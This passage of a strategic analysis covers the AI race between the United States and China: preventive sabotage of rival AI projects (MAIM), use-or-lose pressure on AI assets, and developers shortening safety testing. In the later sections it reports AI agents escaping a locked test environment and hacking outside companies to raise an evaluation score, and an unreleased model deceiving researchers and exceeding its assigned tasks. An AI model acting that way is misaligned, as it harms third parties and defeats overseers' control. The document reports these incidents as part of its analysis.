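| Chance that the attack starts a nuclear war (w) | q* if s = 0.2 | q* if s = 0.5 | q* if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 10 percent | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 30 percent | never worthwhile | 0.92 | 0.60 |

If sabotage carries a 1 percent risk of war, it is worthwhile on a fairly slight suspicion that the rival will dominate, even if it will probably fail. If an attack carries a 30 percent risk of war and has an even chance of success, it makes sense only when the rival's domination is almost certain. These values are invented, but they may help explain why a government that would never bomb a nuclear power's data centres might readily hack them.

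### Why a state might attack early

A nuclear power with submarines at sea can wait for better evidence of an attack, because waiting does not weaken its ability to retaliate. But a state considering sabotage of a rival's AI project may lose its chance if it waits. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to block the attack.

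Suppose the risk of war is 10 percent, and a year's delay would reduce the attack's chance of success from 50 to 20 percent. The critical risk is 36 percent now and would be 71 percent in a year. A state that sees a 50 percent chance of domination therefore has reason to attack today but would not in a year if its estimate stayed the same. If it waits, it may learn that the danger is real only when an attack is unlikely to succeed, but there is an even chance that a project it attacks now would never have led to domination.

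The three RAND analysts expected the two powers to watch each other's AI work with near paranoia and feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but they argue that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM. They propose talks, inspections and responses that escalate gradually to reduce it.

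Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the pressure exists without any doctrine, since the calculation doesn't depend on either government having heard of MAIM. But following their advice against hardening would keep s high, and the higher s is, the less evidence a state needs before it attacks. Better inspections might reduce suspicion more than vulnerability increases the temptation to attack. MAIM would be safer if the inspections came first, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to bring them about. Until inspections are in place, a developer that expects an attack may hurry too.

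### When a preventive attack becomes likely

Hendrycks and Khoja think that security services will take superintelligence seriously and prepare to disrupt it, because these services already spy on rivals and plan attacks on their technology. Wildeford and Delaney are less sure that governments will understand what is happening in time. They also point out that most people see training an AI as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such norms to change, as they did for nuclear weapons. They argue that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

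Writing for IAPS, Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the MAIM argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will sabotage American AI, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The product is about 25 percent, which he gives as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. But his sabotage estimate counts only sabotage that causes a delay that long, so his figures imply a 42 percent chance of such a delay and a 25 percent chance that the United States also backs down. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that a critic of MAIM does not consider large-scale sabotage far-fetched.

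RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, first released as a working paper by Burdette and Demelash, is more reassuring about war. It covers three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

That finding reverses the usual picture of MAIM, in which the weaker side attacks the leader. It is plausible because a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, while a state still trying to catch up has to act on a prediction. The state with AGI may also have better means of attack than its victim. However, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly after 1945.

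A leader may also fear being overtaken before anyone has AGI. Stokes considers this possibility in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the report behind the call to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centres. The United States was months ahead at the time, but he thought China might make a surprise breakthrough. Besides an attack, he suggests copying or stealing the Chinese system. One of MAIM's defenders, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, counts theft of a model's weights as a form of maiming because it narrows the gap between the rivals, even though it leaves the owner's model intact.

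Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not work. Physical attacks would put the United States or China at war with another nuclear power over an activity that looked harmless.

They still think a government might take the risk, as President Kennedy's did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the alternative were letting its rival gain a decisive advantage. The danger would be greatest if the rival's AIs were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also turn into war more easily if both powers believed they were in an AI race. Delaney adds that once the two countries were fighting over the island,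 an attack on AI infrastructure would seem much less outlandish.

Leaders' disbelief in powerful AI may therefore be keeping the peace, but Rendall and colleagues warn that it also leads governments to neglect the danger of losing control of AI. This makes it hard to know how to advise them. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, takes from the RAND study that war becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI, and asks whether it is better to explain the technology to them fully or mostly avoid the subject. Keeping leaders ignorant would be an unreliable way to prevent war, because a sudden demonstration of what AI can do could convince them in the middle of a crisis.

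According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-titled page about the same research, uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or it could discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. In the calculation above, the outcome depends on the kind of attack. A vague fear, say a q of 0.2, would justify sabotage with a 1 percent risk of war, but it would justify an attack with a 10 percent risk only if that attack was sure to succeed.

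In a collection she wrote with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could increase stability, because much of the danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. Shortening that period would give rivals less time to attack, but also less time to find out that they did not need to.

Mazarr does not expect a single moment when one side must attack or submit. He thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, with large gains in some fields and slow progress in others. In early 2026 he saw little sign that American or Chinese officials expected a sudden defeat. If he is right about the pace and leaders agree, q will stay low for most of the transition.

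### Mutual sabotage as a game

Philip Root's game for RAND opens with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but in a single round both choose sabotage. In the war games that Abecassis describes, both countries similarly kept developing AI while slowing each other down.

Rivals can find it easier to refrain from sabotage when they interact repeatedly, as in the many-round race that Abraham and colleagues modelled. Suppose each country gets 3 points in a round without sabotage and 1 point if both sabotage. If only one does, it gets 5 points and its victim gets 0. If each country threatens to answer a first attack with sabotage in every later round, neither gains by attacking first as long as the chance of another round is always at least 50 percent.

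Root found that repeated play, the prospect of "wonder weapons" produced by AGI, and the option of a preemptive strike each made competition worse in his model. Repetition can worsen competition if a player carries its gains from one round into the next, because a small early advantage then becomes more valuable. The prospects for cooperation improved only when Root added dangers that both countries share and that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

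Katzke and Futerman dispute the starting point because they consider the race a trust dilemma. Trust does not help in Root's single round, where a state would sabotage even a rival it knew to be harmless. In April 2025, Abecassis asked why nobody had yet seen states threaten or sabotage one another's AI projects to stop their progress, except through export controls. The lack of known cases proves little, since successful covert sabotage may not become public. But it is at least as consistent with both governments thinking superintelligence is distant or uncertain as with a game that rewards sabotage from the first round.

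### Resilience as a substitute for second-strike forces

In their AGI Rideout strategy, Frelinger and Mueller apply the Cold War remedy of resilience to the AI industry and add defences against AI-enabled forces. They want the United States to be able to avoid disaster however the AI race develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

Mazarr proposes a similar strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, though he concedes that they trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. The United States would also watch foreign AI work closely and avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would hide, disperse, defend and duplicate parts of its AI infrastructure, and prepare the rest of society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. It would keep enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could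 expect to go unpunished.

In Mazarr's view, MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because it depends on both sides being able to carry out a successful first strike, whereas peace then depended on neither being able to. Hendrycks and Khoja find such comparisons unhelpful, because they base their argument on the particular features of AI. The disagreement matters in practice, since Mazarr wants governments to harden their AI projects, while Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque, heavily hardened race would invite panic.

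Hardening reduces the reward for attacking. In the earlier example, with a 10 percent risk of war, cutting the attack's chance of success from 50 to 20 percent raises the critical risk from 36 to 71 percent, so a rival that saw a 50 percent chance of domination would no longer attack.

But an AI project that survives an attack can continue towards the outcome its rival fears. A surviving submarine can be used to punish an attacker but not to conquer anyone, so an enemy that does not plan to attack can live with it. If hardening convinced the rival that the project would succeed and that its owner wanted domination, the rival's estimate of q might rise from 0.3 to 0.8. The rival, previously willing to wait, would then attack despite the poorer odds. It might also use heavier weapons, or strike before the new defences were finished.

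Making AI assets able to survive an attack therefore doesn't remove a rival's reason to attack, although it may make the attack not worth the risk. The rival has less reason to attack if it can accept coming second. If losing the AI race were worth 50 to the rival instead of 0, its critical risk would rise from 0.36 to 0.73, even if the leader's data centres stayed the same. The closest counterpart to second-strike forces is whatever protects the state that is behind, such as nuclear forces that AI cannot disable and networks that it cannot easily break into.

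This gives the leader an interest in its rival's safety. American measures to counter AI-enabled forces would make the United States less likely to attack a Chinese project, but they would not calm China. China would need its own protection for that, and the United States would benefit from it, just as a business partner in Schelling's example benefits from buying the other a padlock.

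## Use-or-lose pressure: which AI assets are lost if they are not used

If an enemy could destroy a government's weapons on the ground, that government has a reason to fire them early, even if it would much prefer peace. Strategists call this use-or-lose pressure. Some AI assets also lose value if their owners hold them back, but most of these lose it over weeks or months, and the owner usually keeps part of the value.

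### Missiles in silos

A land-based missile sits in a concrete silo whose position the enemy knows. The concrete protects it from a warhead that lands some distance away, which was enough while missiles were inaccurate. Once enemy warheads could land close to a silo, the owner had to expect to lose the missile in a first strike unless it had already been launched. Launch on warning means firing after sensors detect an attack but before the warheads arrive.

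Russian missiles would take about thirty minutes to reach the United States. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the radar network of the early 1960s gave fifteen minutes' warning, and satellites that could detect a launch followed in the early 1970s. The president cannot use all this time to decide, because officers first have to establish that the attack is real, and American missiles would need about seven minutes after the decision to reach high altitude, according to a 1975 RAND study. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, puts it at two or three minutes at best.

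William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, argued in the autumn of 1979 that the warning systems were not reliable enough to justify launching on warning. On 9 November that year, the command that watches for attacks on North America received a false warning. Odom also pointed out that the American missiles would strike "empty Soviet silos", because the missiles they were meant to destroy would already be in the air. Later presidents kept the option anyway, partly because it made a Soviet attack on American silos look less likely to succeed. President Reagan stated in a directive that the United States would not commit itself irrevocably to launch on warning, but would leave Soviet planners unsure what it would do.

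Robert McNamara preferred having enough missiles for some to survive an attack over launching on warning. A witness recalled McNamara telling an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was defense secretary and Kennedy was president, even if that required 10,000 missiles. Submarines were a cheaper way to ensure that some missiles survived. Schelling (1960) observed in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that warning and survivability are partly substitutes for each other, but only survivable forces allow a government to wait while it checks an alarm. They also give the enemy less reason to fear a hasty launch.

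The four-outcome version of Ellsberg's critical risk shows how much difference submarines make. Let L be what a government loses by launching at a false alarm, R the value of being able to retaliate with its whole force, and s the share of the force that would survive an attack. Launching is better than waiting if the probability that the alarm is real exceeds

p* = L / [L + (1 − s)R]

If L is 100, R is 50 and the whole force is in vulnerable silos, the threshold is 0.67. If enough of the force is on submarines that 90 percent would survive an attack, the threshold rises to 0.95. The missiles in the silos are as vulnerable as before, but the government would still have most of its force if it lost them.

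### What makes an asset use-or-lose

Use-or-lose pressure requires two conditions: the owner will lose the asset by holding it back, and will secure its value by using it now. A missile in a silo meets the first condition if the warning of an attack is true. The second is less certain, as Odom's remark about empty silos suggests. Bombers on a runway are in equal danger, but they can take off and come back, so their owner can save them without using them.

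*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, traces the urgency of a nuclear decision either to the imminent loss of an option or to a position that worsens while the government waits. Chambers and colleagues expect the threat of losing weapons to leave a president minutes in the worst case, whereas a deteriorating regional war might leave hours or a few days. In both cases the president can still decide not to fire.

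Most AI assets resemble the worsening position, over a much longer period.

| Asset | What ends its value | How quickly | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile in a silo | An enemy warhead | Minutes | Nothing |
| Technical lead | A rival's better model | Weeks or months | The model and many of its customers |
| Exclusive use of model weights | Theft | At once, perhaps unnoticed | The model |
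| Chip supply | An export ban | From the date of the ban | Chips already delivered |
| Rented computing capacity | The passing of time | Hour by hour | The rest of the contract |
| Knowledge of a software weakness | Repair | Days to years | Whatever the owner has already taken |

### A technical lead

A lead meets the first condition because rivals will overtake the leading model whether or not its developer has released it. Releasing the model meets the second condition only in part. The developer earns money while the model is the best available, but release does not prolong the lead, and it lets rivals train their own models on the outputs.

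If first place adds a tenth to Anthropic's revenue, as in the earlier illustration, a week's delay costs the company about $130 million and a day's delay about $18 million. These sums matter to managers, but a president who takes ten extra minutes might lose every missile in the silos. Ten minutes is only about one seven-thousandth of the median AI lead of about seven weeks, so a company always has time to check a fact or call a meeting before it launches.

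A developer can also benefit from a lead without releasing the model, by using it internally to build the next one. This keeps the model's outputs away from rivals, so a company that expects to gain more from faster research than from sales has a reason to conceal its best model. Either way, the developer is under pressure to use the model early, but only the need for sales favours an early public release.

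### Model weights

Theft leaves the owner's model intact but ends the owner's exclusive use of it. Releasing the model early brings in some revenue before a theft but doesn't prevent one, and serving customers may put the weights on more machines. The second condition therefore fails, and the risk of theft is a reason to improve security rather than to launch early.

A developer may also never get a chance to benefit from acting quickly. Radar can detect a warhead before it lands, but a developer may discover the theft of a model months later or never. If it does discover the theft, it can expect the thief to use the model soon. It then has the same kind of lead it would have over any competitor, but a shorter one, which gives it a reason to launch the model before the lead ends.

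Dispersal protects missiles, but dispersing copies of an AI model's weights can make theft more likely. Suppose a developer keeps its weights at one site, with a 5 percent chance of theft in a year and a 20 percent chance that an attack destroys them. If it stores a copy at each of five such sites, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing every copy falls from 20 percent to about 0.03 percent. But the chance that somebody steals at least one copy rises from 5 percent to 23 percent. A thief needs only one copy, whereas an enemy who finds one missile submarine still faces the others. A developer that fears both sabotage and theft might keep a few heavily guarded backups, preferably encrypted and disconnected from any network.

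### Chips that may stop arriving

American export controls threaten a Chinese company's future chip deliveries more than the chips it already has. The company uses its access to the market by buying chips. Buying early meets both conditions for use-or-lose pressure, because the company may lose the chance if it waits, and chips in its own data centre keep working after a ban.

Chips bought early lose value as they age. If a company would lose 30 percent of a chip's value by buying it a year early and all of its value by going without it, the company should buy early when it thinks a ban that year is more than 30 percent likely. Officials who announce stricter rules months in advance therefore encourage the stockpiling that the rules are meant to prevent.

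This is a rush to buy chips, and it doesn't necessarily lead to a rush to release models. A company short of chips will struggle to serve a popular model and may prefer to save its compute for training. It also has a reason to spread its orders among several suppliers and to hide how many chips it holds, particularly if it got some of them by evading the controls.

### Computing contracts and other bills

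Rented compute loses its value faster than anything else a developer has, because idle hours can't be used later. Anthropic spent more than $100 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Fortune reported that the company's securities filing that November listed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Revenue had grown roughly twelvefold in a year, so the company may earn this amount much sooner, but it has committed to the spending before it can know how long the growth will last.

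These contracts push a developer to keep its chips busy. It can do that without releasing a new model, by running the models it already sells, doing research or, if the contract allows, renting the capacity to someone else. A new model becomes urgent when the existing ones no longer attract enough customers to cover its costs.

Investors may also want to see growth. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous. OpenAI still said it would at first restrict the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers. Investor pressure evidently did not force a full release, though a company about to sell shares also has a financial reason to avoid a disaster.

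A company that is nearly out of cash is closer to the nuclear case. Its creditors might take everything, including the weights, so a risky launch could look better than waiting. In Ellsberg's terms, the value of peace has dropped, which lowers the critical risk. But managers can usually see such a crisis months ahead, and they can borrow, cut spending or sell the company. Google is in something like the position of a country with submarines, because its large advertising profits would let it lose a season of AI sales and still pay its bills.

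### Weaknesses that a defender can repair

Knowledge of an unpatched software weakness is the asset most like a missile in a silo. An attacker can use it to spy or do damage, but loses it once the defender fixes the software. AI models can now find such weaknesses, so this kind of asset is becoming more common.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled the decision of when to use one. Help Net Security's *Equation determines the optimal moment for a cyber attack* gives their two central definitions. Stealth is the probability that the weakness will still be usable in the next period if the attacker uses it now, and persistence is the same probability if the attacker holds back. It follows that an attacker who cares equally about present and future gains should act now if

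gain today > (persistence − stealth) × value of still having the weakness next period

Suppose an attacker can exploit a weakness to gain 10 in an ordinary month or 100 in a crisis, but using the weakness reveals it. One month in ten brings a crisis. If the weakness has a 90 percent chance of lasting through each month, waiting for a crisis is worth about 47, so the attacker waits. If the chance is 50 percent, waiting is worth only about 9, so the attacker gains more by using the weakness immediately. Waiting is the better choice only when the chance is above about 53 percent.

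Faster repair therefore protects defenders in the long run but may bring some attacks forward. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. They described "a limited window" for strengthening defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They also said that AI was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. If they are right, anyone with a stockpile of weaknesses also has limited time to exploit them.

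### The cryptography findings of late 2026

A joint statement by the two companies, published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), described a more serious kind of weakness. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a small software patch will not fix them. Organisations have to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers and uses different mathematics that does not have these flaws.

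Whoever finds such a flaw can publish it, report it privately so that others can fix it, or exploit it in secret. The companies told the US government and withheld their methods. They also withheld the exact dates of discovery, even though they had been competing that autumn for credit for mathematical proofs. Credit can also be lost by waiting, since a rival may publish first. In July Anthropic had published attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained that neither attack affected systems in use, so publication gave criminals nothing to exploit.

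A government that received the December findings might have preferred to keep them for spying. This would be risky because, as the cryptographer Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Whether or not the two companies found the same flaws, their separate success suggests that others could find them too. In the terms of the Axelrod and Iliev model, such a secret has low persistence. The government's own systems also remain exposed while it keeps the findings secret.

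The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government systems and intercepts foreign communications, urged operators of national security systems to move to quantum-resistant encryption faster. It told them to list the cryptography they use and to sort out equipment they cannot update (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). An executive order earlier in the year had already brought the federal deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The NSA's warning reduces the value of keeping the flaws secret, but it doesn't rule out secret use, since foreign networks may change slowly and intelligence agencies may have stored old messages to decrypt later.

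Warning the public before anyone has made repairs is also risky, because hostile researchers learn that there is something to find, and those who already know of a flaw have reason to use it soon. In a hypothetical case, a warning doubles an enemy's monthly chance of finding a flaw from 3 percent to 6 percent.

| Policy | Time until repair | Chance that the enemy finds the flaw first |
|---|---|---|
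| Silence | 3 years | 67 percent |
| Warning, fast repair | 7 months | 35 percent |
| Warning, slow repair | 3 years | 89 percent |

With these invented rates, a warning helps organisations that act on it and harms those that don't. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought the timing was lucky in one way, because AI had become good at finding flaws when the world was already replacing its old cryptography and people were prepared to make changes.

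Secrets are also hard to keep once people suspect something. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, recalls that before AI companies confirmed any cryptographic discoveries, there were rumours that they were withholding some. Officials said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but the mixture of reassurance and urgent advice confused even security experts. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that cryptocurrencies fell sharply that week. Someone who fears that others are about to sell also has a use-or-lose problem, and can sell in seconds.

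The security agencies and companies, by contrast, were working to a timetable of months or years. On that timetable, it made sense to restrict access to the findings, guard the most capable models, and move quickly to new cryptography. Nothing in the episode required either company to release a model early.

A confrontation between states could leave a government only days or hours to use its hidden access to a rival's military network. Persistence falls in a crisis because defenders search their systems and disconnect the most important ones. The stakes also rise. In the example above, a crisis raises the gain from acting from 10 to 100, so the attacker would act even if the weakness was still likely to last.

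It is less clear whether such an attack would secure anything lasting. If Fearon is right that a cyberattack would disable a rival's nuclear command networks only temporarily, a government that used its access would have a reason to launch missiles while the networks were down. The rival might take the network failure as the start of a nuclear attack and fire the missiles in its silos.

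## Short warning and the decision to cut safety testing

A government warned of an attack may respond too late if it waits for better evidence, or start a war by mistake if it acts on poor evidence. The less time it has, the harder it is to avoid both errors. An AI developer faces a milder version of this choice when it hears that a rival is about to launch a model, because it can launch sooner by doing less safety testing.

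### An alarm that can fail in two ways

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling points out that a warning system for nuclear attack can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking aircraft. A better system makes both mistakes less often. With a given system, though, a government that requires less evidence before launching its own forces will miss fewer real attacks but act on more false alarms.

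In Schelling's notation, R is the warning system's reliability, the probability that it identifies a real attack in time, and B is the probability that a false alarm leads the government to attack. Guarding more strictly against surprise raises both. Rational players' fears can escalate in this model, unlike in Schelling's basic game. A frightened government can accept weaker evidence of an attack without deciding to attack, and this makes it more dangerous to the other side.

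Schelling gave general formulas, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose two governments, North and South, value peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5 and being surprised at −0.5. If both attack, or if the victim's alarm works, each gets 0. Each government chooses one of two settings for its alarm.

| | Strict about evidence | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of identifying a real attack in time (R) | 50 percent | 90 percent |
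| Chance of attacking on a false alarm (B) | 1 percent | 4 percent |

North has a 9 percent chance of attacking without good reason, and South has a 15 percent chance. With both alarms on the strict setting, false alarms raise those chances to 9.9 and 15.9 percent. If its rival uses the strict setting, a government does better with the sensitive one when the rival's chance of attacking is above about 10 percent. North therefore switches to the sensitive setting, while South at first has no reason to.

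The switch raises North's chance of attacking to 12.6 percent. This is above the 12.5 percent threshold at which South should switch in response, so South switches too, and its chance of attacking rises to 18.4 percent. The probability that neither attacks falls from 76 to 71 percent, and both governments are worse off than if neither had switched.

South's threshold rose from 10 to 12.5 percent because an alert North would probably detect an attack, which makes a mistaken attack worse for South. This effect can stop the escalation. If North had started with an 8 percent chance of attacking, South would have kept the strict setting.

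Schelling compares the two sides to armed watchmen who patrol the same dark building and may take each other for burglars. Both would be safer if each could trust the other to be slower to shoot. Governments could agree to be slower to launch, but while inspectors can count radars, they cannot see how long a commander would wait to be sure in an emergency. A violation might not be noticed until war broke out.

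### From radar alarms to product launches

For a developer, R is the chance of responding to a rival's launch before the delay does lasting damage, and B is the chance of releasing a harmful model. Cutting safety tests raises both chances. A rival that sees the developer hurrying may expect an earlier launch and cut its own tests, so haste can spread between companies much as nervousness does between North and South.

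But North's false alarms endanger South directly, whereas a company's harmful release may injure customers or strangers without hurting the company's rival. The rival might even win customers by looking more careful. A company therefore has reason to react when a competitor speeds up, but not necessarily when that competitor is reckless.

Good information about rivals also helps less in the AI race than in the nuclear case. A government that launches missiles on a true warning has at least not started the war, but a model that needed more testing is equally dangerous whether the rumour of a rival's release was true or false. Better intelligence would keep developers from rushing in response to false rumours, but it would not make models rushed out in response to true ones any safer.

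Developers have far more warning time than presidents, and a rumour of a rival's launch does not always give them a reason to hurry. If the rival's model will be better, a developer that launches a week before it gains only that week in first place, which was worth about $130 million in the earlier illustration for Anthropic. The rumour creates a firmer deadline for a developer whose current model leads and whose next model would keep it in the lead, because that developer loses little by waiting until the rival launches but much more by waiting longer.

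A week is long enough to weigh the costs, though the company may not count all of them. Suppose one more week of testing would reduce the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. If the accident would do $20 billion of damage, the week prevents $200 million of expected harm, more than the $130 million in lost revenue. But if the company would have to pay for only a quarter of the damage, the week saves it just $50 million in expected costs, so it would do better financially to skip the test.

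A developer can also correct some mistakes after launch. If it runs the model in its own data centres, it can restrict access, block certain requests or switch the model off. It cannot undo harm already done, and it cannot recall the weights of an open model once people have downloaded them. Publishing weights therefore resembles firing a missile more than opening a chatbot to the public does.

Some dangers arise during testing, before any launch. OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. More time for testing would not have helped if the tests ran in an insecure environment.

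### Shorter tests and late safety reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave people to test its models from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, but by 2025 they sometimes had less than a week (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

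The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), another summary of the same report, adds that testing had become less thorough and that OpenAI was devoting fewer resources to reducing risks. City AM linked the change to competition from Google, Meta and xAI.

Part of the drop from months to days may have an innocent explanation. GPT-4 was a large advance on OpenAI's earlier models. A company that releases several models a year, each only slightly different from the last, can reasonably spend less time testing each one. Automated tests are also faster than human testers. But neither smaller releases nor automation explains why people close to the work thought testing had become less thorough, and a model that reasons at length and uses tools gives testers more to check than GPT-4 did.

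Published safety reports are a second, weaker kind of evidence. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, ending OpenAI's long lead, but did not publish its first safety report on the model until about three weeks later. Google described the March version as experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. When a report is late or missing, outsiders cannot use it to check the company's testing while people are already using the model. A late report does not prove that the company tested late or badly, because it may have finished the tests before it finished writing the report.

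### What the companies' rules say about rivals

Frontier developers have written their own rules on which safeguards a dangerous model needs before they deploy it. Some of these rules take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangers such as help with biological and chemical weapons. Its second version came out four days after the Financial Times report.

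When OpenAI announced this version, it said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

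Critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The clause's reasoning resembles the cancellation in the models of AI races. If a rival has already created a danger, the extra danger from a second system may be small, so holding back would lose the company sales without making the world much safer. This is sometimes true, but it is least convincing for dangers that grow with the number of systems or users. For example, if two models can help design a weapon, a criminal has two chances to find a weak safeguard.

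OpenAI's conditions mean that the clause does not permit preemption, because the rival must already have released its system. A rumour or an expected launch is not enough. The clause also would not by itself lead companies to keep cutting safeguards indefinitely, provided that a company that responds stays safer than the one it responds to. Suppose one developer cuts its safeguards from 10 to 4 on some scale of strictness. Others could then cut theirs to 5, staying above the least careful company, but that company could not cite them as a reason to go below 4.

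Other companies have reserved similar freedom. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, and that it would then press the American government to regulate. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This condition was broader than OpenAI's because it could be met if competitors simply did not adopt such measures.

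These clauses show that companies expected competition to strain their rules, but not that any company has lowered its safeguards because of a rival. OpenAI promised to announce such a decision, so outsiders should learn of it if the company keeps its promise. The rules also keep changing. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

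### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's conduct later in 2026 is the best evidence that a developer can slow down while its competitors keep going. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two reasons for stronger safeguards: the break-in at Hugging Face, and early evidence that Astra, a model the company had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its framework.

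OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also tightened its agents' access to networks and research systems. Constantin put the compute overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. On a fixed number of chips, a 50-day training run would then take about 60 days.

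In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that the model did meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said this required stronger safeguards, and it launched GPT-6 Astra later that month.

Four weeks after that assessment, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the decision. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. In internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model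 After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

A developer that believed second place was fatal would hardly have shelved the intermediate version. The decision fits better with a race in which losing a month costs a company money it can earn back. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, so it still had a strong new product to sell. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so the decision probably delayed the improvement by a month or two.

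Safety was also in OpenAI's commercial interest here. Few businesses want an agent that deceives its users and does things they did not ask for. The company had suffered an embarrassing security failure in July, and another would have badly hurt its business. A harder case would be a reliable model that customers liked but that might help someone build a biological weapon. Holding it back would lose the company most of the sales, while other people would bear most of the risk of releasing it.

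### Whether a rival caused the haste

Testing became shorter as competition increased, but this does not establish that one caused the other. OpenAI might have hurried even without competitors, because an unreleased model earns nothing and investors want growth. Better tools could also have both shortened testing and sped up releases. Even two launches in the same week may have been timed to the same conference.

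To show that a rival caused the haste, an investigator would need to know the original test plan, when the company learned of the rival's move, and which tests it then shortened or dropped. A written instruction to skip a test because Google was about to launch would settle an individual case. Outsiders usually know only the launch dates. They could still look for a pattern by comparing testing times before launches that followed a rival's unexpected announcement with those before other launches, but they would need reliable figures for several companies.

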